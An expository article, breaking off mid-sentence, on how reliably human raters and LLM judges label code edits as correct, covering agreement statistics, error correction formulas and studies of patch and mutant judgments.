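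Because of this effect, a kappa cannot be read as a property of the raters alone. Take two raters who are each right about 90% of correct edits and 90% of incorrect edits, and who make their mistakes independently. Their raw agreement is always 82%, but their kappa depends on the sample:

| Share of edits that are correct | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 0.64 |
| 90% | 82% | 0.39 |
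| 98% | 82% | 0.12 |

*High Agreement and High Prevalence* plots such curves for several levels of accuracy and finds that the effect becomes noticeable once one label applies to more than about 60% of items. This effect may explain why kappa was higher for GPT-4o-mini's edits than for DeepSeek's in the refactoring study by Chen Kuang Piao and colleagues. If the raters accepted about 58% of GPT-4o-mini's edits and 80% of DeepSeek's, both kappa scores correspond to raw agreement of about 93%.

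### Gwet's AC1 and the objections to it

Some statisticians consider the low scores a defect of kappa and prefer Kilem Gwet's AC1. It is kappa with *E* replaced by 2π(1 − π), where π is the share of items given one of the two labels, averaged over the two raters. Gwet assumed that raters guess on only some items, picking either label with equal probability, and took a lopsided set of labels as a sign that they seldom guessed. For the first 100 edits, π is 0.9 and AC1 is (0.90 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) = 0.88. For the balanced set, AC1 is 0.80.

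*A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, which Gwet co-wrote, compares the two measures on diagnoses of personality disorders. For schizoid personality disorder, four pairs of raters agreed on 88% to 100% of patients, yet one pair had a kappa of 0.565. That pair's AC1 was 0.757, closer to what a clinician would expect from the raw agreement.

AC1's closeness to raw agreement is not obviously a merit, since raw agreement is what needed correcting. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, show that AC1's chance-agreement term, 2π(1 − π), is the probability that two independent raters with the same habits *disagree*. At a fixed level of raw agreement, AC1 therefore rises as the labels become more lopsided, even though chance agreement becomes more likely. In one of their examples, both raters give 90% of items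 the same label but agree on only 80% of items, the lowest possible with those proportions. Kappa is −0.11 and AC1 is 0.76.

This is a serious drawback when most edits are correct. Two people who each reject a random 5% of edits without reading any would agree on about 90.5% of them and reach an AC1 of 0.90, while their kappa would be 0. Vach and Gerke also warn against using the verbal bands for kappa to interpret AC1, as does *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*. When two raters choose between two labels, researchers can avoid much of the dispute by reporting how many edits received each of the four possible pairs of labels, since anyone can calculate all these scores from those counts.

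### Raters can agree and both be wrong

Suppose we know that half the edits in a set are correct and half are incorrect, and two raters each label 90% of them correctly. If their errors are independent, both raters label about 81% of the edits correctly and both mislabel about 1%. They therefore agree on about 82%, and kappa is (0.82 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.64.

If two reviewers each label 90% of edits correctly and have the same blind spot, they mislabel exactly the same edits. For example, neither may think of `None` as an input. They then agree on every edit and kappa is 1.0, even though 10% of their labels are wrong.

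The same difference decides whether a vote helps. A majority of three raters is wrong when at least two of them are. With independent errors of 10% each, this happens with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%. If all three make the same errors, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, exactly as often as one rater alone. The table compares four groups of three raters, all of whom are right 90% of the time on a balanced set and err equally often in each direction, except that a completely shared blind spot may lie in one direction only:

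| Where the raters make their errors | Raw agreement between any two | Kappa | Error of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never on the same edit | 80% | 0.60 | 0% |
| Independently | 82% | 0.64 | 2.8% |
| Half on edits that fool everyone, the rest independently | 91% | 0.81 | 5.8% |
| All on the same edits | 100% | 1.00 | 10% |

Among equally accurate raters, the group with the highest kappa therefore produces the worst consensus labels. Kappa still has some value because more accurate raters also tend to agree more. But a high score can come from accuracy or from shared mistakes, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which. Adding raters doesn't remove shared mistakes. If five raters made independent errors, their majority label would be wrong less than 1% of the time, but if 5% of the edits fool everyone, the majority will be wrong at least 5% of the time, however many raters there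 are.

Low agreement proves that there are many errors. When each edit has two possible labels and one right answer, one of two raters must be wrong whenever they disagree, so if they disagree on 10% of edits, their average error rate is at least 5%. It could be far higher even though agreement is high, since both may be wrong on edits where they agree. To estimate about 95% accuracy from 90% agreement, researchers have to assume that the raters' errors are independent and that the raters do better than guessing.

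Independence between raters' errors is a strong assumption for code edits. Raters usually work from the same reference patch and rubric, and some inputs are hard for anyone to think of. Keeping raters apart stops them from copying each other's labels, but they can still overlook the same input for the same reason.

### How label errors change a tool's score

Sensitivity is the share of correct edits that raters label correct, and specificity is the share of incorrect edits that they label incorrect. A panel with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80 would reject one correct edit in 20 and accept one incorrect edit in five.

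With this panel, a perfect tool would score 95% and a tool that never produces a correct edit would score 20%. A tool whose edits are truly correct 95% of the time scores 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 91.25%, and one whose edits are correct 50% of the time scores 0.95 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 57.5%. The gap between them shrinks by a quarter, from 45 points to 33.75, as does the gap between any other two tools.

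The tools still rank in the right order if the panel makes errors at the same rates for each. The order may change if one tool's mistakes are harder to spot. Suppose tool A is correct 80% of the time and tool B 75%. Raters accept 95% of each tool's correct edits, but they catch 80% of A's incorrect edits and only 60% of B's. A then scores 80% and B scores 81.25%, so the less accurate tool ranks first. Labelling more edits would only make this wrong ranking look more certain.

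### When few edits break anything

Label errors do the most damage when researchers are looking for something rare. Suppose a model makes 1,000 edits that should leave behaviour unchanged, 20 of them break something, and the same panel reads them all:

| | Raters flag it as a break | Raters accept it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit breaks behaviour | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Edit preserves behaviour | 49 | 931 | 980 |
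| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Raters flag 65 of 1,000 edits as breaks, but only 16 of those are real. The measured rate of breaks is therefore 6.5%, more than three times the true rate of 2%. Most of the error comes from false alarms. Raters wrongly flag only 5% of harmless edits, but there are 980 harmless edits, so the 49 false alarms outnumber the 20 real breaks.

A checker that correctly accepts the 49 harmless edits would seem to make 49 errors if researchers scored it against these labels. Researchers could get some warning from kappa in this case, because two independent raters with these error rates would agree on 90% of the edits but have a kappa of only 0.18.

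Researchers can remove many of the false flags with little effort by asking raters to supply an input on which the old and new versions differ, then running both versions on 65 inputs. This check would not catch the four breaks that the raters accepted, and finding those among 935 edits is much harder.

### Correcting the score

If researchers know the error rates, they can work backwards to the true share of correct edits. Write *p* for this true share, *q* for the share that raters label correct, *s* for sensitivity and *c* for specificity. Raters accept a proportion *s* of the correct edits and 1 − *c* of the incorrect ones, so

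*q* = *sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*) = (*s* + *c* − 1)*p* + (1 − *c*).

Subtracting 1 − *c* from both sides and dividing by *s* + *c* − 1 gives

*p* = (*q* + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1).

For the tool that scored 57.5%, the formula gives (0.575 − 0.20) / 0.75 = 0.50, and for the 1,000 edits it gives (0.935 − 0.20) / 0.75 = 0.98. Both match the true values. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the formula to Rogan and Gladen in 1978 and uses it to correct labels from LLM judges, which are language models that label outputs in place of people.

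Finding *s* and *c* is difficult. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) notes that they are unknown in realistic settings, so researchers must estimate them from a calibration set, a sample whose true labels they know. For LLM judges, those labels normally come from people. To correct the people's own labels, researchers need more reliable evidence, such as a proof or an input that shows a difference, but they can't get it for every edit, which is why they need raters.

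Specificity is especially hard to estimate when incorrect edits are rare. A random sample of 100 edits from the example would contain about two breaks, and with only two, the estimate of specificity could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Researchers could plant breaks, but these may be easier or harder to spot than those a model makes.

Small errors in the estimates can then make the corrected rate badly wrong. In the example, the true sensitivity of 0.95 gives a corrected break rate of 2%, but an estimate of 0.97 gives 4.5%. With an estimate of 0.93, the formula implies that 100.7% of the edits preserve behaviour, which is impossible. The correction also becomes unstable when *s* + *c* − 1 is small, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out. The formula divides any error in *q* by this number, so if it is 0.2, an error of one percentage point becomes five.

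Error rates from one study may not apply to another. Reusing them for a new model means assuming that the judge makes errors at the same rates on that model's outputs, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* calls judge invariance. Reusing human raters' error rates requires the same assumption, and the example of tools A and B shows what can happen when it fails.

The error rates must also be measured in the same unit as the score. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines an LLM judge that looked for failures in conversations with transaction agents. The judge recognised about a fifth of the *patterns* of failure, but the correction requires the share of individual conversation *turns* it would catch. The paper therefore offers its estimate, that true failures are three to six times as common as reported ones, only as a rough illustration. The same mismatch would arise if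 researchers measured how many types of bug their raters can recognise and then used that rate to correct a score for individual edits.

That judge had reported no failures, and the paper argues that without independent human data, such a result puts no limit on the true failure rate. This is true as long as nobody knows what share of these failures the judge detects. If researchers knew that it detected a fifth of them, finding none in a large sample would at least rule out a high failure rate.

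Another method avoids estimating *s* and *c* separately. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes an estimator called PPI++, which takes the average true label in the calibration set and adjusts it by the difference between the judge's average scores on that set and on the full sample. With human labels, it could combine a quick reading of every edit with a thorough check of a few. Suppose quick readers accept 57.5% of all edits and 59% of a random 100, of which the thorough check finds 52 correct. In the simplest version, the estimate is 52 + (57.5 − 59) = 50.5%. The full method multiplies the difference by a factor chosen to reduce random error. Neither version corrects for mistakes that the thorough check makes consistently.

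## How often do people agree that an edit is correct?

Two professional developers usually give a machine-written patch the same label when they compare it with a human-written one. Reviewers agree less when they have to decide for themselves what a good fix requires. The most detailed evidence comes from Le and colleagues, who collected five labels for each of 189 patches. Later studies used students, Google engineers or stricter rules, and agreement ranged from a kappa of 0.31 to identical labels on every patch.

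### Thirty-five developers and 189 patches

Le and colleagues drew 189 patches at random from collections that repair-tool developers had already labelled. Eight tools had written the patches for bugs in 13 Java projects, before language models took over this kind of work. The tools were narrow. Nopol, which wrote 95 of the patches, repairs only faulty `if` conditions, and Kali only deletes statements that look suspicious. Most of the patches were small. The developers had labelled 135 incorrect and 45 correct, and had left nine undecided.

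The 35 developers had an average of 3.5 years of work experience. Each labelled 27 patches in a web interface that showed the machine's patch, the reference patch, the source files, and the failing tests with their output. They answered "yes", "no" or "I don't know" when asked whether the two patches were equivalent in meaning.

All five developers agreed on 118 patches (62%), rejecting 95 and accepting 23. On another 37, at least one developer answered "I don't know" and all the others rejected the patch. On the remaining 34, at least one developer accepted the patch and at least one rejected it.

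Developers reached a majority verdict on 187 patches, rejecting 152 and accepting 35. At least one developer voted against the majority on 12 of the 35 accepted patches (34%), but on only about 20 of the 152 rejected ones (13%). This fits the task, since one differing input is enough to reject a patch, while accepting it requires confidence that no such input exists.

Cohen's kappa averaged 0.691 across pairs of developers, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.734. If about a fifth of the definite labels were "correct", this alpha means that two developers agreed about 91% of the time. Le and colleagues consider these scores as good as those of well-regarded search engine benchmarks, but by Krippendorff's thresholds they support only tentative conclusions.

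The developers rarely answered "I don't know". Le and colleagues report 44 such answers among 750 labels (5.9%), although five labels for each of 189 patches would make 945. Developers also spent longer on patches that they disagreed about or could not judge, which suggests that they were reading the code.

### A second look by the dissenters

Some disagreements come from carelessness and others from different standards. To find out which, Le and colleagues wrote to 11 developers who had each disagreed with the majority about a patch and asked them to look at it again, without mentioning the disagreement. Eight replied, and five switched to the majority's label.

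The other three kept their original judgments. One was unsure about a complex expression, one pointed to a small difference that others might ignore, and one thought the two patches were meant to do similar things. The last two apparently understood the code but applied different standards of equivalence, and a second reading does not resolve that difference.

With only eight replies, the share of dissenters who would switch could be anywhere from about a quarter to nine tenths. Nobody asked the majority to look again, and some of them might have switched too. Still, the result suggests that many disagreements are slips that a second reading can correct.

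### Tool authors against independent developers

Authors of repair tools usually label their own tools' patches, which invites the suspicion that they are too generous. Le and colleagues compared the authors' labels with the majority of the independent developers:

| Tool authors' label | Majority: incorrect | Majority: correct |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 133 | 2 |
| Correct | 10 | 33 |
| Unknown | 9 | 0 |

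The authors' labels match the majority's on 166 of 187 patches, or 88.8%. In ten of the 21 mismatches, the authors accepted a patch that the majority rejected, and the reverse happened in only two.

Leaving out the undecided cases, the authors accepted 10 of the 143 patches that the majority rejected (7.0%) and rejected 2 of the 35 that it accepted (5.7%). These rates are nearly equal, so the imbalance of ten to two arises mostly because far more of the patches were wrong, rather than because the authors were generous. The authors had labelled competitors' patches as well as their own, and the comparison does not separate the two, so it cannot show whether authors favour their own tools.

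Labeling errors distort the published results even when they are unbiased. Of the 43 patches in the table that the authors labeled correct, the majority rejected ten, or 23%. Of the 135 labeled incorrect, the majority accepted only two. Tools are judged by their number of correct patches, so a tool's reputation depends on the less reliable of the two labels.

One disputed patch concerns a stopwatch whose `stop()` method should record the time only if the watch is still running. The human developer's fix checked the watch's running state, while Nopol's patch checked whether the stored stop time was still −1. The tool authors accepted Nopol's patch, but the independent developers rejected it. To decide whether it is correct, a reader has to find every method that can change the stored time while the watch is running, and those methods are outside the patch.

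### Developers against generated tests

Le and colleagues also used two programs that generate tests automatically, DiffTGen and Randoop. Both treated the human-patched program as correct and searched for inputs on which the machine-patched program behaved differently. DiffTGen identified 27 patches as incorrect and Randoop identified 31. Only seven patches were identified by both, so the combined total was 51.

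The developers had rejected all 51 patches by majority vote. This is the study's only check on their accuracy that does not rely on another person's opinion. If the 51 were typical of incorrect patches, we could be 95% confident that majority voting catches at least 94% of them. They may not be typical, because test generators find the differences that are easiest to trigger. However, the developers spent about as long on these patches as on the rest, so the 51 were not obviously easier for people to judge. The tests offer no comparable check on the 35 patches the developers accepted.

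The tests would have been a poor replacement for the developers, since they missed two thirds of the patches that the majority rejected. If every patch without an exposed difference counts as correct, the tests' labels agree with the majority's at a kappa of only 0.146. The tests were more useful as a second opinion for the tool authors, who had left three of the 51 patches undecided and accepted a fourth patch.

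How much such tests find depends heavily on how researchers generate them. Ye and colleagues exposed 274 (72%) of 381 patches that tool authors had labelled incorrect. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, warn against comparing this with the earlier result of 51 of 189, because the 189 include correct patches. Counting only the 152 rejected patches, the earlier figure is 34%. The remaining gap may have several causes, including different patches, an additional test generator and a broader definition of what counts as a difference, but Wu and colleagues note that nobody has measured how much each contributes.

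Wu and colleagues also caution that the 35 developers did not maintain the projects whose code they judged. Their consensus is a consistent outside opinion, formed without direct knowledge of what the software was supposed to do. According to the published version of the study, independent reviewers make mistakes too. Le and colleagues propose repeating the study on programs with complete formal specifications, for which a verifier could prove a patch correct.

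### Conflicting labels for one patch

Careful people can differ widely over a single patch, as they did with Chart-3, a bug in the Java charting library JFreeChart. The library stores the lowest and highest value of each data series, but when it copied part of a series, the copy kept the old extremes. The human developer's patch resets them during copying. The repair tools Arja, DeepRepair and jGenProg all produced a patch that instead recalculates the extremes in the method that handles a new data item.

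Ye and colleagues collected the published labels for this patch. The Arja paper called it correct, the DeepRepair paper called it incorrect, and the jGenProg paper left it undecided. The independent developers in the study by Le and colleagues had rejected it. After discussing the patch with Ye and colleagues by email, the DeepRepair and jGenProg teams eventually agreed that it was correct.

The agreement does not fully settle whether the patch is correct. Le and colleagues list a GenProg patch for Chart-3 among the 27 that DiffTGen flagged as incorrect. jGenProg reimplements GenProg for Java, and this appears to be the same patch. If so, the final label "correct" contradicts both a majority of five developers and a test that found a different output. The test may have raised a false alarm, for instance by using an unrealistic input. But Ye and colleagues do not address that test, so the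 label is based only on the discussion.

### Students check the accepted patches

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2019) set out to study correct patches in *How Different Is It Between Machine-Generated and Developer-Provided Patches?* They started with 185 patches that tool authors had labelled correct. For 11 of these, they used Le and colleagues' earlier verdicts, and removed two patches as a result. To check the other 174, they recruited 27 third-year undergraduates who had taken several Java courses. Three students labelled each patch, answering the same question as the professional developers and using much the same material.

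The students agreed unanimously on 153 patches (88%) and accepted 151 of them. They split two to one on another 20 and gave three different answers on one, which the researchers then labelled correct. In all, the students rejected six patches, leaving 177 for the study.

The students' 88% is well above the 62% for professional developers, but it does not show that the students were better judges. Wang, Wen and colleagues report no kappa, but Fleiss' kappa calculated from their counts is between 0.29 and 0.37, depending on how many of the dissenting students answered "I don't know". It is low because nearly all the labels were "correct".

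Many of the patches were also easy to judge. Only 45 of the final 177 had code that differed from the human developer's patch, so for most of the others the students only had to recognise the same change. If all their rejections and disagreements involved patches that differed, they were unanimous on 50% to 59% of those patches. That is no better than the professionals' rate, even though three people reach unanimity more easily than five.

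The check probably let some wrong patches through. The final 177 include one Nopol patch each for JFreeChart and a mathematics library, and three patches by the tool ACS for the Lang library. Ye and colleagues list the same numbers of accepted patches for these tools and projects. Using generated tests, they found that both Nopol patches and one of the ACS patches were wrong, and the tools' authors confirmed it. Some labels came from the earlier study, so it is unclear whether the students or the professional developers had accepted these three.

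### Google engineers with and without a shared rubric

In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025) asked whether a patch is a valid fix. This is broader than the question in the studies so far, which was whether a patch is equivalent to the reference patch. They worked with bugs that had been reported by Google's sanitizers, tools that watch a running program for errors such as the use of uninitialised memory.

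In the first experiment, three of the researchers judged 52 test-passing patches for five bugs. Each read the bug report and the reference patch, wrote their own list of requirements for every bug, and labelled all 52 patches valid or invalid. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.31. They disagreed because they understood the causes of the bugs differently and had different views on whether to tolerate unnecessary changes and what to require beyond correct behaviour. Sometimes they had also misread the code.

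Each rater then labelled the patches again with a colleague's rubric, which made it possible to compare the influence of the person with that of the rubric:

| Comparison | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| Two raters, each with their own rubric | 0.19, 0.37 and 0.39 |
| One rater, with two different rubrics | 0.35, 0.36 and 0.49 |
| Two raters with the same rubric | 0.53, 0.67 and 0.84 |

Two people using the same rubric agreed with each other more closely than one person agreed with their own earlier labels after changing rubrics, so the rubric seems to have mattered more than the rater. The 52 patches are weaker evidence than 52 independent cases would be, because there are about ten patches for each bug. If two rubrics differ in one requirement for a bug, all ten of its labels may change.

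The researchers then studied their disagreements and agreed on a rubric template that asks for the cause of the bug, a checklist of requirements, and examples of acceptable and unacceptable solutions. They wrote new rubrics in this form and gave them to three new raters, who reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.66 on the same 52 patches. The increase from 0.31 is consistent with the result of the rubric exchange, but the raters had changed as well as the quality of the rubrics, so better rubrics may not explain all of it.

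Agreement was lower on a larger and more varied set of 115 patches for 48 bugs. Three raters labelled each patch with a shared rubric that two people had reviewed. They were unanimous on 81 patches (70%), and alpha was 0.60, a level at which Krippendorff would discard the data. Shi and colleagues sorted the other 34 patches by the reason for the disagreement:

- On 15 patches, a rater had overlooked a requirement in the rubric.
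- On nine, the raters disagreed about unnecessary changes.
- On eight, the rubric was unclear, incomplete or contradictory.
- On two, they disagreed about whether the code worked correctly.

The last figure may understate how often engineers disagree about behaviour, because a requirement in the rubric can also concern behaviour. The paper's sample rubric requires a variable to start with a particular value, and a rater who missed a wrong value would fall into the first group.

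After discussion, the raters labelled 25 of the 34 disputed patches (74%) invalid and the other nine valid. They had labelled 46 of the 81 undisputed patches (57%) invalid and the other 35 valid. The higher rejection rate among disputed patches would make sense if many disputes ended when one rater pointed out a requirement that the others had missed.

### Why the scores differ

*Decided or Open?* (Nafis, 2026) reports the highest agreement. Nafis and a second annotator judged 104 patches without seeing each other's labels and agreed on all of them. They followed one strict rule, counting a patch as correct only if it behaves like the developer's fix on every input that can reach the method.

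| Study | Who labelled | Against what | Patches | Unanimous | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues | 35 professional developers, five per patch | Reference patch | 189 | 62% | Kappa 0.691, alpha 0.734 |
| Wang, Wen and colleagues | 27 undergraduates, three per patch | Reference patch | 174 | 88% | None reported; Fleiss' kappa 0.29 to 0.37 from the counts |
| Shi and colleagues, own rubrics | Three of the researchers | Each rater's own requirements | 52 | Not reported | Fleiss' kappa 0.31 |
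| Shi and colleagues, shared rubrics | Three new raters | Shared requirements | The same 52 | Not reported | Fleiss' kappa 0.66 |
| Shi and colleagues, larger set | Three of the researchers per patch | Shared requirements | 115 | 70% | Alpha 0.60 |
| Nafis | The author and a second annotator | Reference patch, with a strict rule | 104 | 100% | None reported |

Much of the difference in agreement probably comes from how broad a question the raters were asked. Raters who compare a patch with a reference patch only decide whether the two behave alike, while those who judge validity must also decide how much tidying up to tolerate and which style of solution to require. On the larger Google set, two raters agreed on about 80% of patches, compared with about 91% among the professional developers in the 2018 study. The mix of patches may explain part of this gap, because most of the developers'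 majority verdicts (about four fifths) were rejections, and the developers disagreed less often about rejected patches than about accepted ones. But alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was also lower on the Google set (0.60 against 0.734). The refactoring study by Chen Kuang Piao and colleagues also compared edits with a reference, and its kappas were high too (0.864 and 0.774).

Agreement also depends on which patches are rated. Mistakes are easy to see when a tool deletes suspicious statements, and a patch identical to the reference is easy to accept, so both kinds raise raw agreement without testing the raters much. The Google patches came from a modern repair agent and had all passed the test that exposed the bug, so the Google scores are probably a better guide to current AI-written edits than those from 2018. However, the Google patches cover only one company's code and mostly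 C++ bugs of a few types.

It is unclear whether more experienced reviewers agree more often. The students and the professionals judged different patches, so their agreement rates can't be compared directly. Le and colleagues spread 20 junior and 15 senior developers evenly across their groups but did not report agreement separately for juniors and seniors.

### Does a shared rubric make labels more accurate?

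Shi and colleagues present a shared rubric as the basis of reliable assessment. Their results show that it makes labels more alike, but this does not by itself establish that the labels are more accurate.

If half of the 52 patches were valid and each had one right label, the kappa of 0.31 with separate rubrics corresponds to raw agreement of about 65%, and the kappa of 0.66 with a shared rubric corresponds to about 83%. The raters' average error rate is at least half their rate of disagreement, so it was at least 17% with separate rubrics and at least 8.5% with a shared one. The shared rubric therefore lowered the minimum error rate, but the actual error rate remains unknown because raters who follow the same mistaken requirement agree with each other.

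First drafts of rubrics often contain mistaken requirements. For the larger set, a language model drafted 50 rubrics from the bug reports and reference patches, and people corrected 44 of them. Ten drafts required details of the reference patch that a valid fix did not need, and nine contained factual errors, such as a wrong diagnosis of the bug. If the raters had used these drafts uncorrected, they could have agreed closely with each other while rejecting good patches.

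Review does not remove every such mistake. One corrected rubric still required patches to update a header file and add its dependencies. Shi and colleagues found that Google's LLM judge had rejected patches for not doing this, even though they never used the header and passed the test. A human rater who followed the rubric faithfully would have rejected them too.

A different problem with the sample rubric is that it requires the programmer not only to choose the right starting value but to set it inside the definition of the data structure. A patch that set the same value in every constructor (the code that runs when the program creates an object) could fix the bug equally well and would still be marked invalid. A maintainer might reasonably enforce such a rule. But labels made with this rubric measure compliance with the rule as well as correct behaviour, so a researcher who reports them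 as a rate of correct fixes will understate how often the tool fixes bugs.

The strict rule that Nafis used has a similar drawback. It leaves raters little room to disagree, but any departure from the developer's fix counts as an error, even an improvement. Under this rule, both annotators should reject the patch from Ye and colleagues that raised an exception on an invalid number, although it may be better than the developer's fix.

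None of these studies directly tested whether a shared rubric makes raters more accurate. Such a test would use patches already known to be correct or incorrect, either from a proof or from a legitimate input that exposes a difference. One group of raters would label them with the rubric and another without it, and the researchers would compare the groups' sensitivity and specificity. The 51 patches that DiffTGen and Randoop exposed would supply many of the incorrect ones, but someone would first have to check that the inputs revealing a difference could all occur in practice, as the Chart-3 case shows.

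## Can people see that an edit leaves behaviour unchanged?

To judge whether an edit preserves behaviour, a rater has only the old and new code, with no human developer's fix to serve as a working example of the right answer. The rater must decide whether the two versions behave the same on every input that matters. The most direct evidence on how well people do this comes from mutation testing, a method of checking how good a program's tests are. Someone makes a small change to the program, producing a "mutant", and runs the tests on it. If a test fails, it has "killed" the mutant. If every test passes, someone has to decide whether the tests have a gap or the mutant is "equivalent", meaning that it behaves like the original on every input.

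Equivalent and killable mutants can look much alike. Straubinger, Degenhart and Fraser (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Manually Created Equivalent Mutants*, give these two examples of a changed condition in a Java program:

| Original condition | Condition in the mutant |
|---|---|
| `a > b` | `a >= b` |
| `str.startsWith("--")` | `str.contains("--")` |

The `>=` mutant is equivalent. Its method returns `a` if the condition holds and `b` otherwise. The condition's result differs between the two versions only when the integers `a` and `b` are equal, and then both versions return the same value. The `contains` mutant is killable. If its condition holds, the program removes the first two characters of the text. Both versions do this for `--help` and neither does for `help`, but for `a--b` only the mutant does, leaving `-b`. A test kills this mutant only if its author thought of a double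 hyphen in the middle of a word.

### Two thirds of the accepted claims were wrong

Both examples come from Code Defenders, a game that students at the University of Passau played in a software testing course from 2018 to 2022. Attackers make mutants of a Java class, and defenders write tests to kill them. A defender who suspects that a surviving mutant is equivalent can challenge its creator to a duel. The creator must then either submit a test that kills the mutant or accept that it is equivalent. In some games, a duel also started automatically once several tests (ten by default) had run the mutated code without killing the mutant.

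To find out which claims were right, Straubinger and colleagues pooled 11,261 tests from all the games and ran them on 18,223 mutants of ten classes. The tests killed 16,595 mutants, so these cannot be equivalent. The researchers then compared the compiled code of the mutants that survived with that of the original, both directly and after an extra optimisation step. For 434 mutants the instructions were identical, so these must be equivalent. The researchers read 268 of the nearly 1,200 mutants that remained and estimated from this sample that 5.75% of all the mutants were equivalent.

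Players accepted the mutant as equivalent in 1,000 duels and were wrong in 658. Tests exposed most of these errors, so they do not depend on the researchers' own reading. Two classes, IntHashMap and SparseIntArray, account for 551 of the 658 errors. By the paper's estimates, only about 200 killable mutants of those classes survived the pooled tests, so the tests must have killed at least 350 of the mutants that players had accepted as equivalent.

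Almost two thirds is the share of "equivalent" verdicts that were wrong, not the share of mutants that players misjudged. In the duels where players submitted a test, 640 tests killed the mutant and 441 did not, although 334 of those 441 mutants were killable. (In the paper's text, the 441 and the 334 are separate groups, but the outcomes would then add up to 2,415 duels instead of the reported 2,082.) In all, the duels involved about 1,632 killable mutants and 449 equivalent ones. Players accepted 40% of the killable mutants as equivalent, and 76% of the equivalent ones.

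Paid reviewers would probably do better than these players, who were students, although most were close to finishing their bachelor's degrees. Players could not submit new mutants until the duel ended, and accepting the claim was the quickest way to end it. A player who tried and failed to kill the mutant lost the same points as one who accepted the claim, so there was little reward for trying hard. Players also could not answer "this changes behaviour, but I can't write the test", an option that Straubinger and colleagues suggest adding. Some of the 658 players may therefore have accepted the claim despite knowing that the mutant changed behaviour.

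The mutants were also harder than average, because each had already survived at least one test that ran the changed code. But the players had advantages that most reviewers lack. They had written the mutants themselves, each mutant was a small change, and the classes were small enough to read in full.

### Experienced programmers with no time limit

Acree's doctoral thesis, *On Mutation* (Georgia Institute of Technology, 1980), describes an experiment that removes most of these handicaps. Two competent programmers judged 50 mutants from each of four Cobol programs. Both had worked on mutation testing systems, but neither knew the programs well. They had the source code, no time limit and no contact with each other. Acree first ran tests until the surviving mutants were about half equivalent and half killable, which removed most of the obvious cases. Acree also consulted others when preparing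 the reference answers.

The programmers judged 79.5% and 80% of the mutants correctly. The table compares their errors with those from the game Code Defenders. It includes a second set of answers from the game because, in two of the classes, attackers had to say whether they meant a mutant to be equivalent when they submitted it.

| Judgments | Killable mutants called equivalent | Equivalent mutants called killable | "Equivalent" verdicts that were wrong |
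|---|---|---|---|
| Acree, programmer 1 | 14.3% | 31.5% | about 26% |
| Acree, programmer 2 | 11.1% | 35.1% | about 23% |
| Code Defenders, duels | 40% | 24% | 66% |
| Code Defenders, stated intentions | 1.2% and 1.5% | 42% and 20% | about 13% |

Acree's programmers called far fewer killable mutants equivalent than the students did in duels. Acree thought they marked a mutant as killable when in doubt. This habit is safer when checking refactorings, because calling a killable mutant equivalent is like passing an edit that breaks something. Even so, about a quarter of the mutants that each programmer called equivalent were killable. Acree noted that the programmers had to choose an answer, whereas a tester at work could postpone the decision, run more tests or ask a colleague.

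The stated intentions were correct 88% of the time, but calling every mutant killable would have been right 87% of the time, because only about 13% of the mutants in those two classes were equivalent. Attackers were much less reliable on the equivalent mutants, even though they were describing their own plans, which is easier than judging someone else's edit.

The mix of mutants also explains much of the gap between a quarter and two thirds. Only about 7% of the IntHashMap mutants in duels were equivalent. If Acree's programmers had judged those mutants with their usual error rates, about 70% of their "equivalent" verdicts would have been wrong, because so many of the mutants were killable. The students' "equivalent" verdicts were wrong 87% of the time. In the eight classes other than IntHashMap and SparseIntArray, 36% of accepted claims were wrong.

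### When the answer seems obvious

A more recent study, *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025), gives a different impression. It used a language model to write mutants that imitate privacy bugs in the company's apps. The person who checked 381 of these mutants by hand classed 137 (36%) as equivalent and had to think noticeably longer about only ten of the 381 (2.6%).

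These mutants were easier to judge than those in the other studies. In 93 of them the model had only added a comment, sometimes describing a bug that the code did not contain. The question was also easier, because Foster and colleagues counted a mutant as different if it changed the program's internal state at the point of the edit, whether or not the change ever affected an output. A reader doesn't have to trace the change through the rest of the program, a task the researchers describe as highly labour-intensive.

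The 2.6% measures hesitation, and the study had no independent check on the person's answers. A reader who doesn't think of a double hyphen in the middle of a word will also find the `contains` mutant obvious. The Meta study shows that the difficulty of the task depends heavily on the edits. Renaming a local variable is closer to the added comments, while rewriting a loop to make it faster is closer to the mutants that survive a good set of tests.

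### How often do AI refactorings change behaviour?

The mix of harmless and harmful edits matters as much for refactorings as for mutants. In *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, Dristi and Dwyer (2026) measured this mix for refactorings without human raters. They gave six language models 364 Python programs from three collections of programming problems: all 164 from HumanEval and 100 each from MBPP and APPS. They asked each model to make every program faster and, in a separate request, to simplify it. They also told the models to return a program unchanged if they could not improve it safely.

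This produced 4,368 refactorings. Dristi and Dwyer checked them by differential testing, running the old and new versions on the same inputs and comparing the results. A fuzzer, a program that generates many varied inputs, supplied 2,000 inputs for each function in HumanEval and MBPP and 1,000 for each of the longer programs in APPS. The inputs had to meet each program's requirements, such as the types of its arguments and how they relate to each other. GPT-4 had inferred these requirements for an earlier study, and people had checked them. Dristi and Dwyer classified a refactoring as changing behaviour if even one output differed.

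After removing 830 refactorings that timed out or did not compile, the researchers found that 933 of the other 3,538 (26%) changed behaviour:

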